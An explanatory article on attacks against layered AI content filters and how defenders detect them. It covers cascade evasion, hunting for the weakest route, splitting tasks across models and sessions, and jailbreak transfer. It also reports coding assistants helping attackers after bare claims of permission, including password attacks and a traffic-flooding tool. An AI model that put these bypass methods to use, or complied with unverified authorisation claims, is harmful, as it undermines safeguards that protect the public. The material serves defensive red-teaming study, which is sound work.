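# Attacks on the weakest of several AI content filters, and how defenders detect the probing

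## Content filters, jailbreaks and how several filters are deployed together

A content filter (or safety classifier) is a system, separate from the AI model, that blocks or reroutes harmful requests or answers. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put filters around their models because people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model into giving help that its safeguards should withhold. Filters differ between products, models, languages and topics, so a provider usually has several to defend. An attacker can look for the weakest one, or take a prompt that worked on one system and try it on another. The defender has to know which filters apply to each route into a model, how well jailbreaks that work on one filter work on the others, and how to recognize when somebody is testing them.

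### Trained refusals and separate filters

A safety-trained model refuses some requests itself, using the same network that writes its other answers. A filter runs outside that network. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model's classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that training safeguards into a model can affect its other abilities and makes the safeguards difficult to patch. Developers can update a separate filter in a week without changing the model. Providers still use both safety training and filters, and Anthropic lists classifiers as one layer alongside safety training, access controls and offline monitoring.

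Outsiders can find it hard to tell which layer blocked a request. In Anthropic's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, a classifier's block and the model's own refusal are both labeled "refusal". A separate category field identifies the classifier, according to Anthropic's billing guide. To get a harmful answer, an attacker has to get past both the filter and the model's own tendency to refuse.

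### What a filter reads

An input filter reads the request before the model answers. It can stop an exchange before any harmful text appears, but an attacker can evade it by scattering a harmful question through innocent material. An output filter reads the answer as the model writes it, but it can miss harmful text that looks innocent without the question.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers paired these two kinds. The name comes from the "constitution", a set of written rules from which the company generates training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got through both gaps, and describes a single exchange filter that replaced the pair. This filter checks the request, then checks the answer in small batches as it appears, taking the request into account. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per query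 as in the older pair, but filtering required about 50% more computation.

A probe does not read text at all. While a model processes a request it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds them up and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w the weights, b a constant and σ the squashing function. The model already computes h, so the probe adds almost no computation.

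Turning thousands of token scores into one score for the request is harder. A plain average fails on long inputs because the many harmless tokens outweigh a short dangerous passage. In the earlier study of probes, Cunningham and colleagues instead kept a running score, averaging each token's score with the previous running score, and used the highest value reached as the score for the whole request. One token scoring 0.9 among zeros raises the running score only to 0.45, while three in a row raise it to 0.79. Probes of this kind did about as well as a dedicated filter 2% of the size of the guarded model. Nobody in that study attacked the probes directly, so the comparison probably makes them look better than they would in real use.

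A probe also works only with the model it was trained for, because it reads that model's internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the company had to train a new probe, from the same data, when it wanted testers to attack Fable-like safeguards on an older model. Two products can therefore share a filter design but have slightly different filters.

### Thresholds and the four outcomes

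Most filters score a request or answer and flag it (record it as harmful) if the score is above a threshold that somebody has to choose. Each request then ends in one of four ways.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | True positive: the filter stops an attack | False negative: a missed attack |
| Harmless request | False positive: an ordinary user loses the answer | True negative: normal service |

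Lowering the threshold moves cases from the right column to the left in both rows, so the provider catches more attacks but also annoys more customers.

The bottom row is also far bigger than the top one. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests (its false positive rate). Out of a million requests, it flags 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests. Filter builders therefore often start by deciding how many flags they can accept. In the 2026 work, Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their filters to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation.

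Anthropic accepted many more false positives with Fable 5 than with earlier models. It widened what it calls the "safety margin", the extra requests it blocks because they don't look very clearly safe. At launch, the classifiers fired in just under 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05%, which comes from a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because the 5% counts whole sessions in which any of several much broader filters fired.

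Making a filter better at separating harmful from harmless content is a better way to reduce false positives than moving its threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the biology filter's rules, generating new training data and retraining the filter, after which biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger it. Anthropic also checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from better separation and how much from a looser boundary.

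### Filters in series, in parallel and in a cascade

A route is a way to reach a model's capability, such as an app, an API, a cloud platform or an older version, together with the filters on it. Filters are in series when a request must pass all of them on one route. They are in parallel when they are on alternative routes, so an attacker needs to pass only one.

```
In series:    request -> filter A -> filter B -> answer

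In parallel:  request -> route 1 -> filter A -> answer
        or    request -> route 2 -> filter B -> answer
```

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both when the filters run in series, so that every input must pass both. When they run in parallel, guarding separate routes, both filters catch 81% of attacks, and the other 19% get through by at least one route. Adding a filter in series makes attacks harder, but adding a route never does, however good its filter. Real filters tend to miss many of the same attacks, especially when they share training data, and the more their misses overlap, the closer both the 1% and the 19% move to 10%.

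Running filters in series increases false positives. Two filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag nearly 2%. Many providers would not accept that rate, and running two large filters on every request is also expensive.

The usual compromise is a cascade, where a first filter that uses little compute screens everything and sends only suspicious cases to a better filter that uses more. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built in 2026, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43% of the compute the second filter would use on all traffic. False positives also fall, because the system blocks a request only if both filters flag it.

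For an attacker, a cascade is much closer to filters in parallel than in series, because fooling either filter is enough. A request that the first filter clears never reaches the second. With the numbers above, 19% of attacks get through. In the probe study, Cunningham and colleagues warned that an attacker who makes the weak first stage certain that a prompt is safe never faces the strong one. Defenders can address this by setting the first stage's escalation threshold low enough to catch nearly every known attack, since escalation only slightly delays the user.

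### The arrangement around Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 combines most of these pieces. It has the same weights (the numbers set during training) as Claude Mythos 5. Fable is available to everyone and has extra filters, some of which are removed in Mythos, which is available only to vetted users. At launch, security partners got Mythos without the cyber filters, and Anthropic planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber filters.

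At launch the new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic also lists frontier AI development in the June system card. The filter for cyber requests is a two-stage cascade. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, and anything suspicious goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier. Whether the request is blocked depends on both results.

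In the apps, the request then goes automatically to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason category, unless the developer has turned on the automatic fallback.

The fallback is based on the idea that a weaker filter matters less when the model behind it is also weaker. In the June system card's test of writing working exploits for known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

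That reasoning applies to dangerous capability and little else. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes the system card for the successor, Fable 5.1, on attack tests in which Anthropic left the production safeguards on. Against the stronger of two attackers, 64% of requests went to a fallback model. Every successful attack came from a fallback model's answer, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. Anthropic also noted that fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 alone would have refused. A flagged request therefore goes to another model with its own trained refusals, which can be weaker.

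The arrangement has changed several times since June. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 that month in a dispute over a jailbreak and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). By August, biology requests were falling back to the newer Opus 5. The Opus 5 system card describes safeguards that matched Fable 5's except that they allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so for a while Fable 5 could block a request that Opus 5 allowed by design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, extends the same permission to Fable. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is still one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

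Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, describes how this works for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and four other Claude models. Anthropic now sets safeguards separately for each model and each policy category. Depending on the category, a flagged request goes to a weaker model or fails. Requests that try to extract the model's internal reasoning, for instance, have no recommended fallback. When automatic fallback is on, the response names the model that answered and records each attempt. Later turns of the same conversation can then go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, to disrupt people who try to get around the safeguards at scale. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, which do not include cybersecurity.

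### Three ways to attack a set of filters

The easiest strategy for an attacker is to reuse a jailbreak that worked elsewhere, since jailbreaks circulate publicly and trying one takes a minute. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across many different harmful requests. Public jailbreaks are unlikely to work against a well-maintained filter, because the defender can find them too. One of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got no harmful answer to any single-turn request.

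A more patient attacker tailors an attack to one filter, changing it slightly after each block until a version passes. This takes time and many attempts. Tailored attacks often seem to start from earlier ones. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, had an approach that worked against an earlier version of the Fable safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

In the last strategy, the attacker keeps the request mostly unchanged but tries another route, such as a different model, an older version, a different language or a cloud reseller. This takes little skill and works whenever a provider has neglected one route to a capable model.

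Each strategy tends to leave a different trace in the defender's logs. An attacker who reuses a published jailbreak prompt may send only one or two requests from any one account, and none are flagged if the prompt works. Defenders can still detect the reuse from the wording, because a published prompt is recognisable and is likely to turn up in many accounts soon after it appears.

Tailoring a prompt to get past a filter is noticeable because it produces a long run of near-identical prompts, an unusually high share of which are flagged. The attacker often rewinds the conversation to just before the block and tries again. Anthropic's own automated attacker worked this way, with up to 400 turns and the ability to roll back whenever a filter stopped it. A run of flags that ends in a pass is the worrying sign, because the attacker may have found a version that gets through. An attacker who knows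 defenders look for this pattern will spread the attempts over many accounts.

An attacker who tries several routes to find the weakest filter leaves only a flag or two in each log, so no single log looks alarming. The defender has to combine the logs, which is possible only if every route keeps them. Anthropic now requires all traffic to its Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly to catch attacks that span many requests. Combined logs can still be misleading. Once a conversation has moved to the fallback model, its later turns may bring no new flag from Fable, so counting flags can understate what happened. A developer whose software automatically resends every blocked request to a second model, as Anthropic's documentation recommends, also leaves much the same trail as an attacker looking for the weakest filter.

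## Mapping every route to a model and finding the weakest

A defender first lists each capability worth protecting, such as writing working exploits, and every route by which somebody could reach it. The routes include apps, the API, cloud platforms, resellers, older models and the fallback models that answer blocked requests. Each language and each kind of input (text, images, audio) needs its own entry, because a filter that does well on English text may do badly on anything else. For each route, the defender records which filters run there and their miss rate, the share of test attacks that get past them.

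Part of an inventory for one capability might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Route | Filters on the route | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Three in series | 0.1% |
| Cloud platform | Two in series, one of them out of date | 1% |
| Older model | One | 8% |

An empty cell in the last column would be informative too, because it would mark a route that nobody has tested.

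### The inventory for Claude Fable

The list of routes to a real model can be long. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists eight apps and tools that offer Fable, three versions of the model (5, 5.1 and 5.2), the API, and four cloud services run with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many of these routes probably share filters, so a defender can group them, but only after checking that the filters are the same. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable's biology filter in its own apps and API, and the help page lists the cloud services as "to follow". The same model therefore had different biology filters depending on where a customer used it. The update mostly let more harmless requests through, so the cloud services probably kept the stricter filter. If the update had fixed a jailbreak, the delay would have left the cloud services with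 the weaker filter.

The map needs separate entries for the fallback models, which are currently Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and AI development. A user can also turn off automatic switching and send the same message to a weaker model by hand. The filters check everything Fable reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so the defender has to test those inputs as well as typed messages.

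Vetted customers have separate routes. Besides Mythos, Anthropic runs a verification programme for cybersecurity work on Opus and has introduced another that gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards on several models. On these routes vetting partly replaces the filter, and an attacker could realistically bypass the vetting by stealing an approved customer's login. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that researchers at the networking company Cisco found attackers who appeared to be using compromised corporate AI accounts and API tokens, although nothing in the article suggests that the stolen accounts had special access.

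Defenders should also test whether the capability behind a weak filter is worth protecting. When Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since the Amazon findings had led the US government to put export controls on Fable. If the result is right, the gap in the filter gave attackers very little they could not get elsewhere.

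### Routes that providers neglect or cannot see

A provider under pressure tends to fix the route that people are complaining about. In January 2026, xAI restricted image generation by its chatbot, Grok, on the social network X after Grok produced undressed images of women and children. Most X users now needed a subscription to make images, but people could still make them for free in the standalone Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X then announced that it would stop Grok on X from producing images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. Matthews (2026), in The Washington Times, quoted Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics, who could still produce nudity on Grok's own website in ways that Grok on X did not allow. It isn't clear whether xAI overlooked the other route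 or left it open on purpose, but an attacker can use it either way.

Resellers are harder to map because the provider may not know how they work. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models through their own accounts without documenting where the requests go. The model behind such a service may not be the one advertised, so a tester who measures a miss rate through it may be measuring another company's model, whose miss rate does not belong in the inventory.

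### Filters in series often miss the same attacks

The 0.1% for the provider's app in the table assumes that its three filters fail independently. If they miss 10%, 5% and 20% of attacks, the share that gets past all three is then

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But if every attack that gets past the best filter also gets past the other two, the app misses 5% of attacks, fifty times as many. It cannot miss more than that, because the best filter stops the other 95%.

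Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters that see the same prompt and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. When ρ is zero, the formula just multiplies the two miss rates. ρ rises as more of the same attacks get past both filters.

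*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much filters' misses can overlap. It tested filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database, on 560 actions they should have blocked. Two of the filters were AI models acting as judges, and each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing a judge with a filter that only matches patterns in the text worked much better. The pattern filter missed 13.4% on its own, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

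Yang also converts these results into a number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the filters' separate miss rates. The two judges come to about 1.3 layers, and the judge with the pattern filter to about 2. So a second filter of a different kind can be worth far more than a second filter of the same kind, even if it is less accurate. Greater accuracy can also add nothing. An extra set of rules cut the pattern filter's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but every additional action it blocked was one that any three of the judges together would already have caught.

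Nobody was attacking Yang's filters, though, and they may not stay independent under attack. An attacker who knows the rules can phrase an action so that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the pattern filter missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set from a field its rules didn't cover.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two older open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and optimised attacks against each safeguard separately. Attacks on different safeguards tended to succeed for the same harmful requests. Two runs of one attack on the main model without safeguards agreed about as closely (a correlation of 0.62), so much of the overlap may come from some requests being easier to get answered. Still, no pair of safeguards clearly differed from that level, so there is no good evidence that any two of the seven made up for each other's weaknesses.

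They also found that, wherever the data were good enough to compare, the complete stack let through more attacks than separate measurements of its parts predicted. It also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, against a predicted 60%. The miss rate depended heavily on the attack. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of requests under one attack and 19% under another that used a thirtieth of the search budget. A defender should therefore measure each complete route, and record which attack produced each miss rate and when.

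### Routes in parallel and why averages mislead

With miss rates of 0.1%, 1% and 8% on three parallel routes, the attacker's chances depend on how they choose. One who knows which route is weakest succeeds 8% of the time. One who lands on a route at random succeeds about 3% of the time. One who tries the same attack on all three gets through at least once with probability

1 − (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.92) ≈ 9%,

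if the failures are independent, or 8% if they are nested.

An average weighted by traffic looks much better than any of these. If 90% of customers use the app, 8% the cloud platform and 2% the older model, the average miss rate is about 0.33%. That number is right only if attackers spread themselves over the routes in the same way as customers, which they have no reason to do. A neglected older model barely affects the average because few people use it.

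A defender who relies on averages can also work on the wrong route. Making the app's filters perfect would lower the success rate of an attacker who tries every route only from 9.0% to 8.9%. Cutting the older model's miss rate to 1% would lower the attacker's success rate to 2.1%, and retiring that model would lower it to 1.1%. The app's filters still matter because the app's 0.1% miss rate may be wrong. If the filters' misses are nested and the app actually misses 5%, the attacker's success rate is 13.5%.

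Confirming that a route has a low miss rate takes many tests. If a tester tries 100 attacks on a route and none gets through, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 attacks without a miss. In an inventory with dozens of routes, chance has likely inflated the highest measured miss rate, so it makes sense to retest the worst few routes before rebuilding their filters.

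### Uneven protection within one model

Language and type of input can matter as much as the choice of product. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, compared four models in US English and Mexican Spanish. They took 363 attack scenarios covering illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and had native speakers translate them. Nine people rated the answers in each language on a five-point scale of harm, which produced 52,272 ratings. An attack counted as successful if a rater gave the answer anything above "not at all harmful". That is a low bar, so the rates are useful mainly for comparison:

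| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Attacks succeeded more often in English than in Spanish overall, 27.8% against 22.6%, even though developers do most of their safety work in English. The weakest route differed from model to model. Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, did worst on English text, and Alibaba's Qwen did worst on Spanish text. Claude's results hardly varied. A tester working only in English would have ranked Pixtral as the most vulnerable of the four models, and one working only in Spanish would have picked Qwen.

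In Spanish, the odds of success fell by more than half for role-play attacks but were about 1.6 times as high for attacks that used a harmful image. Ford and colleagues think this is because safety training teaches models to respond to English rhetoric in particular, while images depend less on language. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because they tested the models only from outside and could not distinguish a model's own refusals from blocking by a filter.

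Different people rated the two languages, so the comparison between them is less certain. Ford and colleagues point out that if the Spanish-speaking raters were more lenient, every model should have shifted in the same direction, and Qwen did not. This rules out uniform leniency, but the two groups could still have disagreed about particular kinds of answer. The prompts were also translations, sent as single messages. Spanish also has a great deal of training data. Earlier research that the study cites found that translating malicious English prompts into languages with little data made attacks succeed far more often, so a defender cannot assume the Spanish result would hold for a small regional language.

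Filters can also be weaker in some languages and on some topics. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, according to its *Default safety policies*. The company warns that quality might vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of filters against the rules of particular platforms and industries. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful content found. On Instagram's rules, the filters averaged 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. They generally held up better under attack on the more severe topics. Filters probably should be stronger on those topics, but a provider that reports only one score for "harmful content" would hide the difference.

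### Misuse that combines several models

An inventory of one provider's routes leaves out everyone else's models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed why this matters in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They split harmful tasks between two models. A strong model with good safeguards did the difficult part, which looked harmless, and a weaker model with poor safeguards did the easy part, which was plainly harmful.

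On 300 tasks that called for code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Alone, Llama succeeded about 3% of the time, even when it did both parts of the task itself, and Opus never succeeded. Opus never had to give a harmful answer, so a filter that checked each of its answers separately would have found nothing to block. The gain was smaller for some pairs: Mixtral 8x7B, a weak model that succeeded in 25% of tasks alone, reached 31% with Opus. The results were graded by another AI model rather than by security experts, and all these models are now long out of date.

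Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless answers from a safeguarded model could close about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. Attackers have many weaker models to choose from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that in general nobody can monitor such models centrally.

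An attacker can also divide a task among several sessions with one model. *Magnet* (2026) compares misuse attempts in a single message, over a longer conversation and across separate sessions. Spreading the task over sessions helped attackers against some models but made no meaningful difference against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. A provider can test whether its own model has this weakness.

Remembering earlier requests helps only if the provider can tell which ones belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) gathers 11,393 harmless requests for the same 365 pieces of software functionality that a set of attack tasks needs. If attackers and ordinary users both use new accounts that look alike, the provider has to treat them alike, so it can't stop more attackers without blocking more ordinary users.

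Combined attacks change what defenders need to test, because a filter's miss rate counts only the harmful answers that get past it, and these attacks may involve none. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models together and continuing to do so after release, since an attacker could combine a provider's model with any new one from another company. A provider could also record in its inventory how much its model helps someone who already has an unfiltered one. This is much harder to measure than a miss rate. If the model helps a lot, the best response may be to restrict access to the capability, since a stricter filter would block so much harmless work.

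### How hard real attackers try

All of these measurements come from researchers, who may be more persistent than the average criminal. In August 2026 Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of real attackers' prompt logs. The logs came from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and Axios reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed them online.

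The attackers rarely used sophisticated methods. Most of the time they claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no elaborate encoding or trick prompts. Some attackers claimed to own the system they were attacking, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty (a program that pays people to report flaws). Others spread a task over several sessions, and one group divided its operation among agents so that each handled only a small, innocent-looking part. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected to that group's work.

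Models sometimes refused, but not consistently. In one collection of 64 sessions, the AI declined to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation. In other sessions, it started attacking passwords once the same person briefly claimed to own the site. Another attacker was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, using what seemed to be nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had supplied the basic tool.

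Talos gives no counts for "most", and its sample favours attackers careless enough to leave their logs where others could find them. More careful attackers may well use better methods. The logs also mainly show models agreeing or refusing in conversation, so they are better evidence about trained refusals than about separate filters. They don't show that the filters on a model like Fable are as easy to bypass through conversation.

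They do suggest which parallel figure applies. An attacker who uses whatever tool is already installed resembles the one who lands on a route at random, with a 3% chance in the example above. An attacker who moves on after a refusal is closer to the one who tries every route. Talos describes an attacker who spent a long time trying to persuade a model to find flaws in Telegram apps, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The first model's provider could have counted the refusal as a success for its safeguards.

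A defender can test plain claims of permission on every route with little effort, and the Talos logs are a good reason to test them before more exotic attacks. Fixing the weakness is harder because professional security testers make the same claims truthfully. Talos also found what looked like a legitimate researcher, working within the written limits of a private bug bounty, who produced more than 40 findings with the model's full assistance. A filter that rejected every claim of permission would have blocked that work too. Verification programmes avoid this problem by checking the customer instead of the claim, but they create accounts that are worth stealing.

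## Measuring whether a jailbreak carries over to another model

When somebody publishes a jailbreak for one of a defender's routes, or for a competitor's model, the right response depends on transfer, meaning how often a jailbreak found on one system (the source) works on another (the target). If jailbreaks usually transfer, a provider has to treat every published one as a possible threat to its own systems. It also has to consider attackers who practise in private on a downloaded model and arrive with a finished prompt, because they leave no run of failed attempts in the logs. Researchers have disagreed about transfer since 2023, partly because they have measured different things.

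### Building a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table with source systems in the rows and target systems in the columns. Each cell holds an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. Testers fill in the table by choosing a set of harmful requests, developing jailbreaks for them on each source separately, and sending every jailbreak unchanged to every target.

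Here is an example with invented numbers. A is a weakly guarded open model, B is a larger model from the same developer, and C is a well-guarded model from another company.

| Jailbreaks found on | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 4% |
| B | 72% | 60% | 9% |
| C | 60% | 36% | 20% |

The diagonal shows how well each set of jailbreaks works on the model it was developed on, and the other cells show how well it carries over to other models. The last column shows the results for attacks on C. Jailbreaks developed on B get through C more than twice as often as those developed on A, so B is the better model for the company that runs C to watch.

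The matrix isn't symmetric. Jailbreaks from C work on A 60% of the time, while jailbreaks from A work on C only 4% of the time, mostly because A is an easy target. The averages by target (columns) range from 11% to 71%, while the averages by source (rows) all fall between 39% and 47%. Jailbreaks from C even work better on A than on C. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks that ran its own transfer test, found the same pattern for several real attacks and suggests that it arises when the source is more capable or more safety-aware than the target.

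Testers can allow for easy targets by subtracting the success rate of the same requests with no jailbreak. If A answers 30% of the plain requests and C answers 1%, C's jailbreaks add 30 points on A, and A's jailbreaks add 3 points on C. The choice of baseline can even change which direction of transfer looks stronger. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), one learned attack strategy succeeded 31% of the time when carried from Llama 3 to Mistral and 18% in the other direction. Compared with an existing attack method, which succeeded 25% of the time on Mistral and 9% on Llama 3, the transferred strategy added about 6 points on Mistral and 10 on Llama 3.

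Some studies skip the development step and try one fixed set of jailbreaks on every system. They then ask what share of the jailbreaks that beat the source also beat the target:

transfer from A to C = (jailbreaks that beat both) / (jailbreaks that beat A)

transfer from C to A = (jailbreaks that beat both) / (jailbreaks that beat C)

If 500 of 1,000 jailbreaks beat A, 50 beat C and 45 beat both, the transfer rate is 9% from A to C (45 of 500) and 90% from C to A (45 of 50). The correlation between two filters' misses, used earlier for filters in series, doesn't show this difference because it is a single number for the pair.

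### What has to stay the same

The cells are comparable only if testers hold constant the harmful requests, the effort spent on each source model, the number of tries at each target model, the model settings and the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful.

The number of tries on each model can strongly affect measured transfer. A jailbreak that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A study that allows ten tries on the target but only one on the source will therefore overstate transfer.

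The measured transfer rate depends heavily on the judge, which decides whether each attack succeeded. Some early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer was useless or harmless. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) warn in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that weak judges make transfer look much more common than it is. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used an automated judge that put the average rate of non-refusal at 53%. An audit of the judge's labels lowered the estimate to 28%.

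Test conditions are harder to keep constant with commercial models. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports 21% success in a preliminary test of transfer from open-weight to proprietary models, but results varied with model settings and even time of day. Public competitions have a different problem, because contestants choose which model to attack and for how long. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) notes that contestants could see a strategy work on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the measured transfer.

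### The dispute over adversarial suffixes

The modern argument about transfer began with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which reported that adversarial suffixes found on small open models such as Vicuna also worked on commercial models. These suffixes are strings of mostly meaningless text, found by automated search, that can get a harmful answer when added to a request. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) put the effect at around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

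Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested how general the result was. They took three combinations of source models that had worked for Zou's team, produced three suffixes from each, and tried them on 13 open models. For each model, they subtracted the success rate without a suffix from the rate with one.

Suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Some worked on Koala-7B, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but not on OpenChat-3.5-7B. On six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average gain was close to zero. Suffixes developed on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the other. Even suffixes developed on the larger model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Two other attack methods also transferred inconsistently.

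When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the earlier experiment with the original set-up, they got similar results. They also saw transfer to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4. They conclude that the two studies disagree because theirs tested a wider range of models. So the 2023 figures seem to have been about right for the models in that study, but the belief that suffixes transfer to nearly every model was wrong.

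The developers of all six resistant models had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. The developers of the other models had used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, including refusals. Several fine-tuned models refused plain harmful requests nearly as well as the preference-optimised ones, so testing only plain requests would not have revealed how much weaker they were under direct attack. After 100 steps of the search, suffixes had raised the success rate by at least 40 points on the fine-tuned models but had not raised it on two preference-optimised ones, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

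The study's best-controlled comparison is evidence against the idea that preference optimisation makes models resistant. Meade and colleagues trained one small, 1.3-billion-parameter model by both methods on the same dataset, and the two versions were about equally easy to attack. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or had too little data, which could be right. But several of the resistant models had also gone through extensive human attack testing before release, which could explain much of the difference.

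### Why some jailbreaks transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They used a "refusal direction", which researchers calculate by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones:

refusal direction = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

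Adding this direction to the activations on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, and subtracting it on a harmful prompt suppresses refusal. The team produced 10,000 suffixes for each of two small models and measured what correlated with successful transfer. Requests whose activations pointed less strongly along the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. Suffixes that transferred tended to push activations away from that direction and also to shift them at right angles to it. How similar two requests were in meaning predicted transfer only weakly. The study also found the usual asymmetry: suffixes from the better-guarded Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama.

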